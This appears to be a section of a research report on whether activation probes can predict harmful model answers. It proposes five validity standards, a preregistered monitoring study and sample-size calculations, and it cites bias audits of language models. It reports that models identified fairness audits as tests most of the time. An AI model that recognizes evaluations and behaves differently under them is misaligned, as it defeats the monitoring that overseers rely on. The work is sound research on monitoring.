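Racial bias in models' hiring decisions has changed between generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favored White applicants by 2.1 percentage points in 2023, favored Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. A measure validated on the 2023 model could have predicted the wrong direction of bias a year later.

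### Five standards

The failures of WEAT and its successors, together with the earlier evidence on probes, suggest five requirements for a study that claims to predict harmful behavior from activations.

1. Researchers record the behavior separately from the measure, and later. The measure must not influence the behavior, as GPT-4's written associations could, and the people or models grading the behavior must not see the scores.
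2. The measure matches the behavior. To forecast whether a model will answer a harmful request, a probe should learn from the model's own answers to such requests, under the system prompts and settings used in practice.
3. Adding the measure improves on the best output measures available. These include a strong text monitor with the same text as the probe, the model's probability of opening with a refusal, and its record on similar requests. To claim that the improvement comes from the model's own computations, researchers also need controls such as a replay or another model's activations.
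4. The improvement doesn't depend on particular wording or on requests that the model refuses. The measure should distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones among requests worded in the same style, and still do so when researchers leave out every refusal.
5. A given score means the same thing in every model the researchers compare. Suppose a score of 0.7 goes with harmful answers 20% of the time in one model and 60% of the time in another. The score could rank requests perfectly within each model and still mislead anyone comparing the two.

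Psychologists call the last property measurement invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends checking for it before treating a difference in scores as a difference in the underlying trait. WEAT lacked it across languages. In the standard Spanish translation, nearly all the abstract nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the word lists so that the test would not partly measure grammar.

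A measure that meets all five standards may still stop working once training rewards the model for a better score or the model's users benefit from changing the score. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes a similar problem with benchmarks that become targets.

### A study that would meet them

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a probe at the end of the user's request can forecast harmful answers from a model that is about to be released. The study could run as follows:

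1. Before release, the researchers train the probe on the model's own graded responses. They then fix the layer, the output measures for comparison, the grading rules and the analysis, and publish the plan.
2. They build one predictor from the output measures alone and another from the output measures plus the probe. They set each to flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless conversations from recent use.
3. After release, they record both predictors' scores for each request before the model replies. The scores don't affect the reply.
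4. Graders who can't see the scores judge a random sample of replies, including replies to requests that neither predictor flagged.
5. The researchers compare the share of harmful outcomes that each predictor caught. They report the result separately for each style of wording and for requests the model didn't refuse.
6. They repeat the study on models from other developers, training a new probe for each but keeping the rest of the plan. They also check whether equal scores go with equal rates of harm.

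The sample of harmless conversations has to be large because the false-alarm rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 conversations should produce about 100 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. With ten false alarms in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Grading only flagged conversations would take less work, but it would leave out the harmful outcomes that both predictors missed and make their recall look too high.

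The plan should also state in advance how large an improvement would matter. Abdullah X did this by treating any effect within 0.10 standard deviations as practically zero. Here, the researchers might require the probe to raise recall by at least 5 percentage points. They would call it useful if the whole 95% interval for the improvement lay above 5 points, and not useful enough if the whole interval lay below. Otherwise they would report an inconclusive result.

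A finding of no improvement is convincing only if the study could have detected one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of racial bias in five models, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested their analysis by adding disparities of known size to the data and checking whether it recovered them. The analysis estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller one from zero. The researchers in the probe study could similarly train copies of the model to answer a known additional share of harmful requests, then check whether their analysis detects the increase.

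Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is also a reason to use real conversations where possible. When they showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes, the models chose this answer every time. But they also chose it for 74% of disguised requests that contained no comparison between groups, so the multiple-choice results greatly overstate how often the models recognized an audit.

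### How many harmful outcomes are needed?

The accuracy of a recall estimate depends on how many harmful outcomes a study contains, not on how many conversations it contains. If *r* is the true recall, the number of independent harmful outcomes needed to estimate it within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / 0.05²

The table applies this to three values of recall. The last two columns use base rates from earlier examples, and the lower rate is OpenAI's count for self-harm content from GPT-5.4.

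| True recall | Harmful outcomes needed | Conversations at 100 per 100,000 | Conversations at 3.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 385,000 | 10.4 million |
| 80% | 246 | 246,000 | 6.6 million |
| 90% | 139 | 139,000 | 3.8 million |

Since nobody knows the recall beforehand, a careful plan would use 385 harmful cases. At 50% recall, the 38 harmful cases in Gao's test of planted instructions would give a margin of error of about 16 points, and Karne's 344 requests would give one of about 5.3 points.

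The outcomes also have to be independent. If each request appears five times and the probe's success on repeated attempts correlates at 0.4, the researchers would need 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 times as many harmful outcomes, or about 1,000 instead of 385.

Researchers need even more data to show that the probe adds enough to the output measures. Suppose that, out of 385 harmful outcomes, the combined predictor catches 60 that the output measures miss, but misses 30 that they catch. Recall rises by 30/385, or 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3.0 to 12.6. This is evidence that the probe helped, but the gain could be smaller than the 5-point minimum set in advance. If the same pattern continued, the researchers would need about 1,120 harmful outcomes for the whole interval to be above 5 points.

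A large developer could collect this many cases of common kinds of misconduct from ordinary use, probably with an automated grader and human checks of a sample. It would have to rely partly on test requests for the rarest kinds. If a model answers 30% of a set of harmful requests, about 1,280 requests would supply 385 answered ones. The estimate would be just as precise, but it would apply only to the kinds of requests in the test.

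### How far does the comparison with people hold?

Some problems that limited research on the IAT are much easier to solve with models. A psychologist usually sees a person make a particular decision once, while a researcher can run a model on the same request a thousand times and estimate its probability of complying. Researchers can also train a copy of a model to misbehave and compare it with the original, whereas psychologists can't find two people who are identical except for one attitude.

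Activations are also more directly connected to behavior than response times are. A slow response in an IAT is indirect evidence of an association, and the delay doesn't cause the person to discriminate later. A model's activations help produce its output, and researchers can change them to see whether the output changes. When Sun and colleagues inserted activations representing race into Llama 3 8B, the share of biased word associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studied hiring decisions in which models showed bias that their written reasoning did not reveal. Removing directions related to race and gender from the activations reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every setting tested.

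Evidence from intervention experiments supports the idea that activations contain useful information, but it can't replace a test of prediction. A direction may change behavior when researchers push activations far along it, yet explain little of the ordinary variation in behavior between requests. A probe may also predict behavior well from information that the model doesn't use.

The analogy is also imperfect because the IAT measures how people perform on a task, which by this report's definitions makes it closer to an output measure than to an internal one. A nearer equivalent in a model might be the length of its reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that the content moderation dilemmas on which six models wrote more reasoning also took people longer. When a model used twice as many tokens on a dilemma, people typically took 6% to 21% longer, depending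 on the model. The IAT's modest record is therefore not direct evidence that probes will fail, but it is better evidence about which mistakes to avoid when testing them.

Models are harder to study than people in one important respect: there are few of them, and they are closely related. Many learn from overlapping text, and developers often train one model on another's answers. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that biases in hiring are correlated across language models. For estimating an average, *m* models whose results correlate at ρ provide only as much information as this number of independent models:

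m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective sample size is about three. This matters a great deal for claims that probes work on language models in general, or that an audit score can identify which models will misbehave. It matters less to a developer validating a probe on one model, because the relevant sample is that model's conversations.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a sample. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) treats each model as one individual. Other studies treat a model as a population and create "individuals" by assigning it different personas, but the results may then depend on which personas the researchers choose.

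Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. In some respects, the tests worked as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores. The correlation was 0.47, although with 17 models the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.78. Most models were also about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the questions. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make little difference, had a large effect. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answers to the sexism questionnaire only 19% of the time.

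The questionnaires then failed to predict behavior. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to give Black and White users more unequal housing recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters praising women for their warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women may trigger a model's safety training in a way that a request for a letter does not.

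Lin describes a similar failure in a test of whether GPT-4 could reason about other people's false beliefs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when researchers changed the story so that an object was on a box instead of in it. Newer models may well pass that version, but researchers still need to validate a test on models even if psychologists have validated it on people.
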